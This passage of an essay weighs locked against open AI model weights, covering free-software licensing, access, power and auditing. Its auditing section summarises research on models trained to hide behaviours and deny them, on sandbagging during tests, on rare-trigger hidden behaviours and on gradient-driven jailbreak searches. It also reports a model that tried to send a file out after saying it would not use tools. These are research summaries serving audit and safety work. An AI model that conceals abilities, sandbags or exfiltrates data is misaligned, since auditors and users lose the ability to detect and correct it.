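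But the design mainly serves the developer, as its stated aim of protecting the model from the customer implies. OPAQUE calls the Manifest an "open standard" because anyone can read and implement its rules, but that openness does not extend to the models it protects. The customer does not fully control even the surrounding software. If its engineers fix a security flaw in the program that runs the model, the key service will reject the altered version until it is approved. A company with open weights could install the fix right away.

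### Access without a data centre

Builders can also question how much open weights are worth to people who cannot run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a model and making it accessible. It points out that published weights are of little use to someone without the computing power and technical skill to run them, and that a model also has to suit the user's needs, for example by working in their language.

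Figures from early 2025 show how expensive the hardware for running a downloaded model can be. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision required at least eight H100 GPUs, which cost about $200,000 in total. DeepSeek v3 required eight newer GPUs costing about $256,000. Neither figure includes the servers, electricity or staff. A small clinic could download either model for free and still be unable to afford the hardware to run it.

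Some users lack the skills to work with published weights, which weakens the claim that publishing them gives everyone access to a model. If nobody at a clinic knows how to inspect or change the weights, being able to do so may be worth little to it. A developer that sold the clinic a locked model on a ready-made machine, with a simple interface and technical support, might help it more than one that published a very large file.

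However, an API meets the same need, usually at much lower cost. Solaiman and colleagues note that APIs and chat interfaces spare users the expense of hardware and much of the technical work. DeepSeek's API charged $1.10 for a million output tokens (short pieces of text). For the price of the eight GPUs, a customer could have bought more than 200 billion output tokens. A locked local copy needs roughly the same hardware as an open one, and that hardware must also support the lock. The access argument is therefore a good reason to offer hosted models, but it does little to support locked copies.

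The case for a locked copy must rest on the other advantages of running a model locally. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, a stable version, freedom from external dependencies and unrestricted fine-tuning. A copy with a well-designed lock can provide privacy, as well as a stable version for as long as permission lasts. If the lock is revocable, the recipient still depends on whoever can revoke access. Fine-tuning is unrestricted only if the recipient can change the weights without asking permission.

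Open weights can also help people who never download them, because other companies can host an open model, compete on price and offer versions that run on cheaper machines. Llama 3.1 was available through other companies' APIs, and small models derived from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer. The owner of a locked model could also let other companies host it, as OpenAI did with its closed model GPT-4. But each new host would need the owner's approval, and so would anyone who wanted to make a smaller version for the clinic's existing computers.

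## The view that openness requires a copy that can be changed and kept

Many advocates of open models object most to having to ask for the owner's approval. They hold that a model is open only if the people who have it can change their copies and nobody can take those copies away. This idea comes from the free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in the 1980s because he wanted people to control the programs on their own computers.

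### The four freedoms applied to weights

Stallman's GNU Project set out to write an entire operating system that its users could change and share. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* counts a program as free if its users have the freedom to:

- run it as they wish, for any purpose
- study how it works and change it
- redistribute copies
- distribute their modified versions

In "free software", "free" refers to liberty, so companies may charge for copies. The GNU Project reasons that software, unlike a chair or a sandwich, is easy to copy and change, and that everyone who has a program should benefit from this. A file of weights is also easy to copy and change.

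Under the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The same requirements apply to weights on their own. The developer must also supply the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tried out the definition found that the research models Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not. Many ordinary open-weight releases therefore don't meet the definition either.

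Locked weights fall much further short. The GNU Project holds that people must be able to run a program without communicating about it with the developer or anyone else, which rules out both per-query tokens and periodic renewals. A sealed appliance that never expires would avoid this problem, but it would still contain a filter. Free software may include code that rejects certain inputs because users can remove that code, whereas only the key holder can remove the filter from a locked model.

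Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the form in which a developer would prefer to edit it. The GNU Project does not count deliberately obscured code, so neither the scrambled file that an OML user receives nor an encrypted one would qualify. Users must also be able to run their changed version in place of the original. If they can make only changes that someone else considers improvements, the program is not free, however good the approved fine-tuning tools are. They must also be able to pass on copies without asking permission, but a locked copy does not work on a new machine until the key holder approves it.

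Finally, the freedoms must be "permanent and irrevocable as long as you do nothing wrong", so a developer may end a user's licence only if the user breaks its terms. A lock that the key holder could use only against users who break the terms would meet this condition but still fail the others. Many key holders could not promise to limit a lock in this way, because governments can overrule them, as the US government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

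### Why permanence matters to the benefits

These definitions describe openness but don't measure its benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) connects the features of open models to their effects. Its 25 authors, who include people at Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, treat a model as open if its weights are widely available. They start from the five properties mentioned earlier: broader access, customisation, local use, and developers' inability to rescind access or to monitor use.

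The first two columns of this table summarise the benefits Kapoor and colleagues describe and the properties they say each one needs. The third extends their analysis to revocable models by listing what a key holder could undo.

| Benefit | Properties it needs | What revocation could undo |
|---|---|---|
| More people decide what a model may do | Broader access, customisation | Versions the key holder dislikes |
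| Innovation | Broader access, customisation, local use | Products built on the model |
| Science | Broader access, customisation | The chance to repeat an experiment |
| Transparency | Broader access | Continued scrutiny by outsiders |
| Less reliance on a few models and companies | Broader access, customisation | A competitor's supply |

Kapoor and colleagues do not say that any of these benefits requires irrevocable release. They come closest when they discuss science, where researchers need continuing access to a particular model to reproduce a result, and developers of closed models undermine this by regularly retiring models. Earlier in the paper, Kapoor and colleagues note that open release is irreversible and attribute both the hopes and the fears about open models to that fact.

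The other benefits also depend on irrevocability, because people are less willing to build on something that can be taken away. Suppose a start-up spends a year fine-tuning a model for a language with few speakers. Its product is a modified version of the original model, so a key holder that could switch off the original could also switch off the product. The start-up could not easily train a replacement. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more. The key holder could also do harm without revoking anything, by waiting until the start-up had no alternative and then raising the price of renewal. A start-up that foresaw these risks might decide not to build on the model.

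Revocability also weakens customisation, one of the properties the paper lists. Kapoor and colleagues object that developers of closed models alone decide what those models will and will not do. They give the example of researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed models without safety filters. A key holder might allow such changes and then refuse to renew permission after a newspaper wrote about them, so the researchers could customise the model only as far as the key holder would tolerate.

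Critics of open release are right that the same permanence protects harmful uses. People have fine-tuned open image models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Many of these models run on a laptop or a phone, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Better safeguards in future models will not affect the copies people already have. Kapoor and colleagues are less certain about other dangers. Six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed did not fully assess how much open models add to existing risk. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but that was in early 2024, when models were much less capable.

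A lock that let a developer recall the image model could also let it recall the start-up's translation model. If a harasser and a scientist hold the same file, the developer can make the file permanent for the scientist alone only if it can tell the two apart, and then everyone depends on the developer's judgement. But some benefits need less permanence than others. A company might be satisfied with a key that lasts as long as it sells its product, but someone may want to repeat a scientific experiment decades later.

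Permanent weights do not guarantee the benefits of open release either. Researchers who study how a model acquires its biases also need its training data. Developers of open models usually do not see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve. Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to do little to reduce the concentration of power among companies that supply chips and computing.

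### Free software on locked machines

Advocates of openness have argued about hardware locks before. In the 2000s, TiVo sold digital video recorders that ran Linux, a free kernel (the core program that manages a computer's hardware). Linux is under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv2), which requires anyone who distributes the program to provide its source code and let others change and share it. TiVo's customers could get the code, but the recorder could detect a modified version.

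Accounts differ about what happened next. The GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* describes appliances that shut down when they detect modified software, a practice Stallman named "tivoization". Kühn led the Free Software Foundation's effort to make TiVo comply with GPLv2. In *"Tivoization" & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL* (2021), he recalls that owners could install a modified Linux, but that on recorders released in 2006, TiVo's own recording application then stopped working. The owner still had a usable computer with video hardware and could install a free recording program on it. Kühn thought this was a good outcome because it encouraged people to switch to free software.

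Stallman disagreed and wrote a clause against the practice into version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL3). It requires a company that sells a consumer product containing covered software to provide "Installation Information", including any keys that customers need to install and run modified versions. The modified software must also keep functioning. Stallman told Kühn in 2012 that he wrote this requirement specifically to stop a company from disabling its own application in response to a change. Manufacturers may still use cryptographic keys for any purpose, and the GNU Project explains that they must disclose a key only if the owner needs it to modify the covered software on that device.

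The clause does not apply to products made almost exclusively for businesses and organisations. This matters here because hospitals, banks and governments are the most likely customers for locked models. But the exception only limits what the licence requires, and the GNU Project still does not consider software free if a machine will run modified versions from others but not the user's own.

Many Linux developers opposed the clause, and in September 2006 ten Linux maintainers rejected the draft licence. In *The Dangers and Problems with GPLv3*, Bottomley, Chehab and colleagues (2006) called media companies' attempts to control devices that people own "deeply disturbing". But they would not accept a licence that restricted what anyone could use the software for, and they saw a ban on locked devices as such a restriction. They argued that freedom of use had allowed people and companies with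 competing aims to work on Linux together. They also thought that the clause would catch harmless uses of encryption, and that which locks were abusive was a political question nobody should settle for other contributors.

FSFE's *Tivoisation explained* estimated that the draft's wording would probably affect fewer than ten hardware manufacturers. Torvalds did not sign the maintainers' statement but held a similar view. In a post reproduced in foss-north's conference slides, *Tivoization*, he wrote that he could not see any sane way to distinguish "good" signers of software from "bad" ones.

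Linux never adopted the new licence, and the argument continues. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software licences, sued the television maker Vizio for the source code of its Linux-based sets. In December 2025, a Californian judge ruled that GPLv2 does not require Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software in a way that keeps the television working properly. Torvalds (2025), in *GPLv2 affirmation*, welcomed the ruling as support for his view that the licence covers software and not the hardware it runs on. The Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never asked for what the judge rejected. It expected the rest of the case to go to trial in late 2026.

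Linux also stayed on the older licence for practical reasons. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, argues that if Linux had required manufacturers to accept modified versions, much of the industry might have moved to another system and taken its financial support with it. The licence gives people freedom only if they use the kernel. Some developers would have accepted that risk for a licence with stronger guarantees.

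This second camp's tolerance of TiVo's lock does not imply that it would tolerate locked weights, because TiVo's lock took away much less. TiVo's customers could read the Linux source code, change it, keep it forever and run it on other machines. Torvalds can distinguish between free software and the locked hardware it runs on because people already have the software. Someone with an encrypted model has no equivalent copy. A closer parallel to TiVo would be a phone that runs a published open-weight model but accepts only the manufacturer's version of it.

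The maintainers' main principle counts against many locked models, because they opposed restrictions on use and a filter that recipients cannot remove is one. The compromises available for ordinary devices also do not work well for locked models. Corbet suggests that the Conservancy might accept something like the developer mode on Google's Chromebook laptops, which lets owners install their own software if they give up some features. The laptop still works after that change, but under OPAQUE's scheme, a recipient who changes the approved software gets no key and cannot run the model.

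### Who gains power from open copies

The GNU Project's case for free software is largely about power. If users do not control a program, its developer does, and through the program the developer controls the users. Competition among developers does not solve this, because "a choice of masters isn't freedom". Kapoor and colleagues make a milder argument about AI. As people increasingly get information and communicate through AI models, a few companies' rules about acceptable behaviour affect everyone, much as the rules of social media platforms do. Open models let others set different rules.

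In the 2022 chapter on structured access, Shevlane doubts that giving more people copies of a model spreads power. He uses a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to argue that someone who receives an unrestricted model gains a freedom to use it, but no power over how others use it. People who talk about "democratising" AI may mean that many people can use it, or that people can decide together how developers design and deploy it. Open release achieves the first and makes the second harder, because anyone with a copy can ignore a collective decision.

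Shevlane also suggests that organisations that already have authority, data and money may gain the most from technology that is available to all. Making handcuffs widely available does not give everyone the power to make arrests, because police officers have legal authority that other people lack. An employer can use AI to monitor its staff, but the staff cannot ask to use the same system to monitor their employer. A developer that controls access, however, could refuse to serve a government that wanted to use AI for political repression.

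The advocates would accept much of the first point but would not see it as a criticism. The GNU Project does not want users to have power over one another. It says that if you pass on a program, you are "not entitled to impose your purposes" on the people who receive it. Its freedoms are also collective, because people who cannot program can use versions that others have changed, and a community that dislikes a developer's decisions can maintain its own version. The Open Source Initiative considers this ability to "fork" a system without further permission central to open source. Forking gives people no vote on what the developer does, but it lets them keep and develop the model independently.

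The handcuffs analogy has some force, since using an open model still takes expertise and computing power, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. But handcuffs have one main purpose and their use depends on legal authority, whereas a general-purpose model can help an employee write a complaint or a small company compete with a large one. A ministry or a large bank can negotiate for access to a closed model, or pay for one of its own, while a village clinic probably cannot. So even if open copies help powerful organisations most, locked copies could leave weaker ones further behind. Although a key holder can refuse a repressive government, it may also be forced to comply with such a government's orders.

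Shevlane's point about collective decisions is harder to answer, because a model can harm people who never use it. Someone whose face appears in a forged sexual image gains nothing from being free to run or fork the software that made it. Once the weights are public, that person has to rely on the law and on the websites that spread the image. But a lock does not give the victim a say. Shevlane accepts that structured access in practice gives power to the developer, and that sharing this power requires a wider system, such as government regulation or standards set by independent civil society groups. Without such a system, the recipients of a locked model have neither the freedom that comes with open weights nor a say in how others use the model.

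### Openness as a right and openness for its results

How advocates respond to a lock depends on why they value openness. The GNU Project holds that everyone deserves control over their own computing. It recognises that some nonfree arrangements fall further short than others, but considers them all "equally unethical". On this view, a ten-year key and excellent research tools would not make a locked model even partly acceptable. A hospital might find the model useful, but the developer would still wrongly control what the hospital's computers do.

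The Open Source Initiative defends much the same freedoms by pointing to their benefits, which the preamble to its definition lists as autonomy, transparency, easier reuse and collaborative improvement. Kapoor and colleagues also discuss the effects of openness, examining the benefits of open models and, separately, the added risk of misuse. Someone who reasons this way can consider giving up part of openness for another benefit. For example, a doctor who mainly wants to keep patient records private might give up the right to copy a model in exchange for a better one.

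People can accept such a trade without calling the model open. OpenForum Europe argues in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that open source is "not a gradient", because describing it in degrees would weaken the test of whether people have the freedoms to use, study, modify and distribute. Someone could agree and still buy a locked model. People who see openness as a right can also compromise, as the exception for business products in GPLv3 shows, but they regard the result as a concession to circumstances, not a form of freedom.

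Many advocates have both principled and practical reasons for openness. The Linux maintainers called freedom of use fundamental, but defended it mainly by citing the contributors it had attracted. Autonomy, the first benefit on the Open Source Initiative's list, is especially hard to trade for other benefits. It results from openness, but people have it only to the extent that nobody else can overrule them. An advocate who values autonomy for its practical effects may therefore object to a revocable lock almost as strongly as Stallman would.

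## Auditing: what can be checked without seeing the weights

People who defend open weights on the basis of their benefits often cite outside scrutiny. Outsiders might check how a model behaves, what happens inside it, or what software surrounds it when it answers. A lock affects each of these three checks very differently.

An auditor can check behaviour with only black-box access, which every lock allows to some extent. Checking the internals requires white-box access, which a lock exists to prevent, so the key holder has to agree. Checking the serving software means finding out which program runs the model, what filters or hidden instructions it adds, and whether it stores or forwards anything. A lock based on protected hardware can make this easier than an API does, because attestation identifies the program. Siddique adds in the Agentic AI Foundation article that identifying a program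 does not establish that it is safe, so someone still has to read the code.

Auditors may also want training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this "outside-the-box" access. Locking the weights makes little difference to this access, since most open-weight releases leave out the training data too.

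### What a sealed copy adds to an API

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, partly because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. Results obtained through an API are less certain to match that behaviour. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), researchers could not reproduce a chatbot's behaviour with the controls the API offered. If the answers change, an outside auditor cannot tell whether the developer replaced the model, rewrote its instructions or altered a hidden step around it, such as a document search.

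A sealed copy on the auditor's own machine removes most of this doubt. The auditor can run the same test in January and June and know that the developer did not change the model in between. The auditor can also keep the tests hidden from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer those questions well without fixing the underlying flaw. In NVIDIA's reference design for running sealed models on a customer's machines, the model provider does not see the inputs or outputs.

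How much of this an auditor gets depends on the lock:

| The auditor wants | Trusted execution environment, no expiry | Periodic licence check | Permission for each query | Split model | Ordinary API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version that stays the same | Yes | Until permission lapses | Yes, while the owner issues tokens | Own layers only | Developer decides |
| Questions the developer cannot read | Yes, unless the approved software reports them | Yes, unless renewal requires a log | Only in designs that hide the input | Server sees intermediate values | No |
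| A number of tests the developer cannot count | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, with the same exception | No | No | No |
| No limit except the machine's speed | Yes, unless the approved software sets one | Yes, unless the approved software sets one | No | No | No |

Under a scheme such as OML, the owner would notice if a university asked for 50,000 tokens in one night. It might suspect an audit or an attempt to distil the model, and in either case it could refuse to issue the rest. A contract can also prevent audits that the technology allows, by forbidding the customer to publish test results or let outsiders use the machine.

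The auditor also has to get a copy of the model. A hospital that has bought one could invite an auditor in without telling the developer, unless its contract forbade this. That is an advantage over an API, where the developer can close the auditor's account. But the audit would cover only the hospital's version, and the developer's public chatbot might use different filters or weights.

### What testing from outside can miss

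Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish several levels of access for auditors. Two of them fall between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access might reveal the probabilities behind an answer, while "de facto" white-box access lets auditors run any procedure on a model but not copy its weights. A willing key holder could offer de facto white-box access through a lock.

Gradients help an auditor search for failures. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether any wording will make a model explain how to build a weapon. With only black-box access, the auditor can try many wordings and vary the most promising ones. Gradients let the auditor calculate which changes to the text are most likely to bring the model closer to giving the forbidden answer, test those, and repeat. This search often produces gibberish that no human tester would think of.

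An auditor can partly get around this by developing an attack on an open-weight model and then trying it on the locked one. Casper and colleagues report that such transferred attacks were among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2. Open models therefore make closed ones easier to audit. But if a transferred attack fails, the auditor learns little, because an attack designed for the locked model might have worked.

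Reading a model's internal activity can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which is hard to get from answers alone. Casper and colleagues consider a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box auditor can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals, but can't test every conversation. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If no classifier can do this, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter either side. The paper acknowledges that such methods are imperfect, and a better classifier might still succeed where the auditor's failed.

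Hidden behaviours with rare triggers are the hardest problems to find. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave differently in an internal state that is rare during testing but common in use. If an auditor runs m tests and each has a probability ε of triggering the state, the expected number of triggers is mε. With 100,000 tests and a one-in-a-million trigger, mε is 0.1, and the auditor has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The paper proves that no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk from such models when mε is small.

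White-box access changes the calculation if the auditor has a probe, a simple detector that recognises the state from the model's internal activity. It is then enough to collect m samples, where

m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) log(12/η)

Here ε_R is the acceptable error in the estimated risk, η is the chance that the estimate misses by more than that, and γ is the quality of the probe. If γ = 0.8 and both ε_R and η are 0.05, about 62,000 samples are enough. The formula does not depend on how rare the trigger is. However, the auditor needs a probe for the right internal state, and finding one may take most of the effort when nobody knows what the hidden behaviour is.

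### What experiments have found

White-box access has a smaller advantage in experiments than theory and individual examples suggest. Researchers usually compare audit methods by training a problem into a model and testing whether an auditor who hasn't been told what the problem is can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

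With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. Another makes the model write the user's next message, and the third drops the chat format and has the model continue plain text. In each case, a second AI model generated many varied prompts. The same techniques gave no improvement without them.

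White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing it. Five tools raised the average success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them, partly because it followed false leads.

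This is encouraging for audits of locked models, provided auditors can control the exact text that goes into the model, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The best tools need that control, and many chat services do not offer it. The approved software on a locked copy could offer it without revealing any weights, so it would be a small concession to auditors. A key holder might still hesitate, because the same control can help people get past the model's refusals.

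Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Writing the first words of the model's answer for it was among the most effective methods in all three settings. White-box methods also helped consistently, but were less effective.

In such comparisons, a white-box tool may seem useful even when the auditor could have learned as much by asking the model to explain itself. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI auditor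 saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict its other decisions.

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, which is when an auditor would most want white-box access, gradient-based tools improved the auditor's accuracy by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Several popular ways of reading the models' internal activity gave no reliable benefit.

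An auditor may learn more about a model by changing it than by inspecting it. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examined five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. After 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

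That is still a poor score, but training was the most effective method they tried. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both deceptive models on that test. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which caused false alarms. An auditor whose locked copy does not allow fine-tuning could not use this method. The game does not cleanly compare black-box with white-box access, because the auditors could already use probes in the first phase, though they put little trust in the results.

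All these results depend on how researchers made the test models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by another method and found that the originals had lost some of their general ability. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, had seemed useless in *Pando*. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damaged test models may therefore have made some white-box tools look worse than they are. But deliberately implanted behaviours may leave clearer traces inside a model than ones that arise by accident, which would make the tools look better than they are.

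On this evidence, an auditor with good black-box tools can find many ordinary faults in a locked model. Lack of access to the weights is a bigger obstacle when the auditor suspects a rare trigger or a concealed ability.

### Ways to look inside without taking the weights

**The developer runs the auditor's tool.** Casper and colleagues describe a scheme in which auditors write and debug their tests on a mock version of the model and its data, then send the tests to the developer to run on the real version. The weights never leave the developer, but the developer sees the tests, and the auditors have to trust that the developer ran them on the right model.

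Some test results could also reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of the products of weights and internal activity, from which someone might reconstruct a model. They suggest letting developers object to a request and having an adjudicator rule on the objection. Unless the adjudicator is independent, developers would effectively have a veto. Without a legal duty to cooperate, the developer also decides whose tests to run.

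**Approved auditors could get deeper access.** An auditor could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. With a locked model, the key holder could instead approve a second version of the serving software that can compute gradients and read internal activity, and release the key to that version only when it runs on an auditor's machine. Current designs assume that customers should not have this access. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists "model internals" among the things the customer is not trusted with.

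Here too, the developer usually decides who gets access and how much. Casper and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it, and Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release. A better system could follow financial auditing, where American law sets rules on auditors' independence and a public board requires them to follow common standards. A similar law for AI could stop a developer from refusing every audit, though the developer might still choose among qualified firms.

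**The audit runs inside protected hardware.** Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a developer and an auditor who distrust each other to produce a result that outsiders can check:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on a test program and a set of questions.
2. A trusted execution environment starts up and proves which software it is running.
3. The auditor sends it the encrypted test, and the developer sends it the encrypted weights. Neither can read what the other sent.
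4. The program runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The hardware signs a statement linking the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.

People who later use the model through the same system can get signed evidence that each answer came from the audited model. This prevents a developer from submitting a well-behaved model for the audit and then serving a different one.

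Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's protected servers and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small Llama model. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. A 10-million-token audit would therefore cost $580 instead of $12, which is hardly an obstacle. But at the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens per second, the audit would take about nine weeks, compared with 14 hours on the graphics processor.

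Most of this penalty comes from the prototype's general-purpose processors, which are slow at this work. The same calculation on them cost $2.61 even without protection. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not build one.

Memory limits also forced them to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Their protocol lets a developer present an audit of a compressed model as an approximation of an audit of the full one. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour should probably insist on testing the version that people will use.

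The prototype tested only the model's behaviour. In principle, the auditor's program could also examine the model's internals, since the weights are readable inside the protected area. The parties would then have to limit what the program could report to keep it from leaking the weights. The design gives the regulator a say in the test and removes the developer's best excuse for refusing an audit, which is the fear of theft. But the audit still depends on the developer loading the model, which the protocol cannot force it to do.

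### A verifiable service with an unexamined model

An audit of the serving software does not verify the model itself. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a hosted service called Model Vault that gives each customer a separate copy of a model. In September 2026 it added an encrypted version that runs in protected hardware, so neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the customer's data. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the company planned to publish all the serving software so that independent auditors could confirm that it does not log, export or leak data.

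Cohere's *Remote Attestation* documentation says that the code is open source and that outsiders can rebuild it and compare the result with the fingerprint the hardware reports. This is a serious form of openness, though Cohere's *Security Model* says some of the underlying firmware remains closed.

The service also weakens one argument for local copies, because any change to the model or the software changes the fingerprint. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, every answer comes with a certificate that the customer can keep. A customer could therefore detect an update that an ordinary API would hide, although this would not give them a right to keep using the old version. An outside auditor can check the certificates later if the service runs on Intel hardware. On AMD hardware, the customer's own software signs the record with a temporary key,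 so Cohere says that third parties cannot verify it afterwards.

None of these checks test the model itself. Cohere offers its own models in the encrypted service alongside open ones such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. A perfect audit of the serving software would give the same reassuring result for all of them, whether each model was honest, biased or dangerous.

Cohere itself has argued that a secure machine does not make a model trustworthy. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (2026) describes a test in which one of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models, running in a closed environment, tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage site in Beijing just after stating in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere competes with Alibaba and had a commercial reason to publicise this. But if the account is right, the fault was in the model's behaviour, and inspecting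 the serving software would not have found it.

### Audits that nobody has to approve

Cohere could run that test without Alibaba's permission because the weights were public. If Alibaba had distributed only locked copies, it could have refused to give one to Cohere, a rival, or made Cohere agree not to publish the results.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes volunteers who audit, uninvited, the published code behind encrypted AI services. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 review of a component that several services share. The volunteers have a mixed record. In August, one small company warned that some of the controls in a service called NEAR AI had no password, but it missed two other flaws that an attacker combined with this one in November.

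In another case, the encryption offered by a service called Venice had a weakness that could have let an insider read customers' answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed it before a researcher known as KTibow found it. A company choosing an approved auditor might well have stopped after the first review, and it would have had no particular reason to choose KTibow.

With a locked model, this kind of scrutiny can continue for any serving software the developer publishes. Customers can test the model's behaviour as far as the lock and their contracts allow. Only people the key holder approves can examine the internals or retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. Approved auditors might do this very well, and could learn more than users of open weights if the developer also showed them its training data and internal test results.

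So auditors with permission can still examine a locked model, especially if a regulator rather than the developer decides who gets permission, but the lock prevents audits by anyone else. A law could require access for qualified firms, but one that also covered rivals, hobbyists and critics nobody had thought to approve would be much harder to write. Locks would also hinder research on auditing methods, since the experiments by Sheshadri, Cywiński, Zhong, Taylor and their colleagues all used open-weight models, which they could alter without asking the developers.

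## Research: fine-tuning, experiments and repeatable results

Auditors change models to find their faults. Researchers and developers also fine-tune, compress and merge models. They remove or alter parts of a model to learn what those parts contribute, and test how well safeguards hold up by retraining models to do harm.

AI companies often build on other companies' models. Cisco's *models dont have passports* examines Nvidia's Nemotron models, some of which started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen and others from Meta's Llama or Nvidia's own models. If Alibaba had locked Qwen, Nvidia would have needed Alibaba's permission to build on it.

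### Studies that needed the weights

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Casper and colleagues credit the release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the state of the art. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work, trained a tool on R1's internal activity to separate it into recognisable patterns. Some of these patterns appeared when R1 abandoned one line of reasoning and tried another.

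Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to see what it causes. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave a Llama model with eight billion weights the words "The truth is the" and set three of the thousands of numbers inside one layer to a high value. The model then produced "lie" instead of "truth". A single prompt doesn't establish what those three numbers do in general, but someone with only a chat window could not have run the experiment.

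In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can make a model resist harmful retraining by keeping dangerous material out of its original training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on the same amount of text. They left one model's text unfiltered. For the others, a program flagged any document containing at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. Another version, in the last phase of training, put back flagged documents that a small classifier classified as harmless.

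The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology text related to weapons. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps (weight updates) of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and the filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities.

A lock on other companies' models would not have prevented the main experiment, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their own. It might have made the preparation harder, because they built the classifier by fine-tuning ModernBERT, an open model for sorting text. They also used a Llama model to extract the list of suspicious terms, but this required only its answers. They published their models, data and code, so a university that cannot afford to train a model on 550 billion tokens can still download one of theirs and try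 a stronger attack.

### What a key holder could permit

A lock can still allow some of this work. The developer could run a fine-tuning service, let recipients train small add-on weights inside protected hardware, or offer a platform for remote experiments. The table assumes a fairly permissive key holder.

| Activity | Developer's fine-tuning service | Add-on weights in protected hardware | Remote experiment platform |
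|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune for a subject or language | Yes, on data the developer accepts | Yes | Yes, if it allows training |
| Remove or alter parts | No | Only through the add-on | Yes, during an experiment |
| Compress | No | No | Can measure the effect but not take the result away |
| Merge | No | Can combine add-ons | Only with models on the platform |
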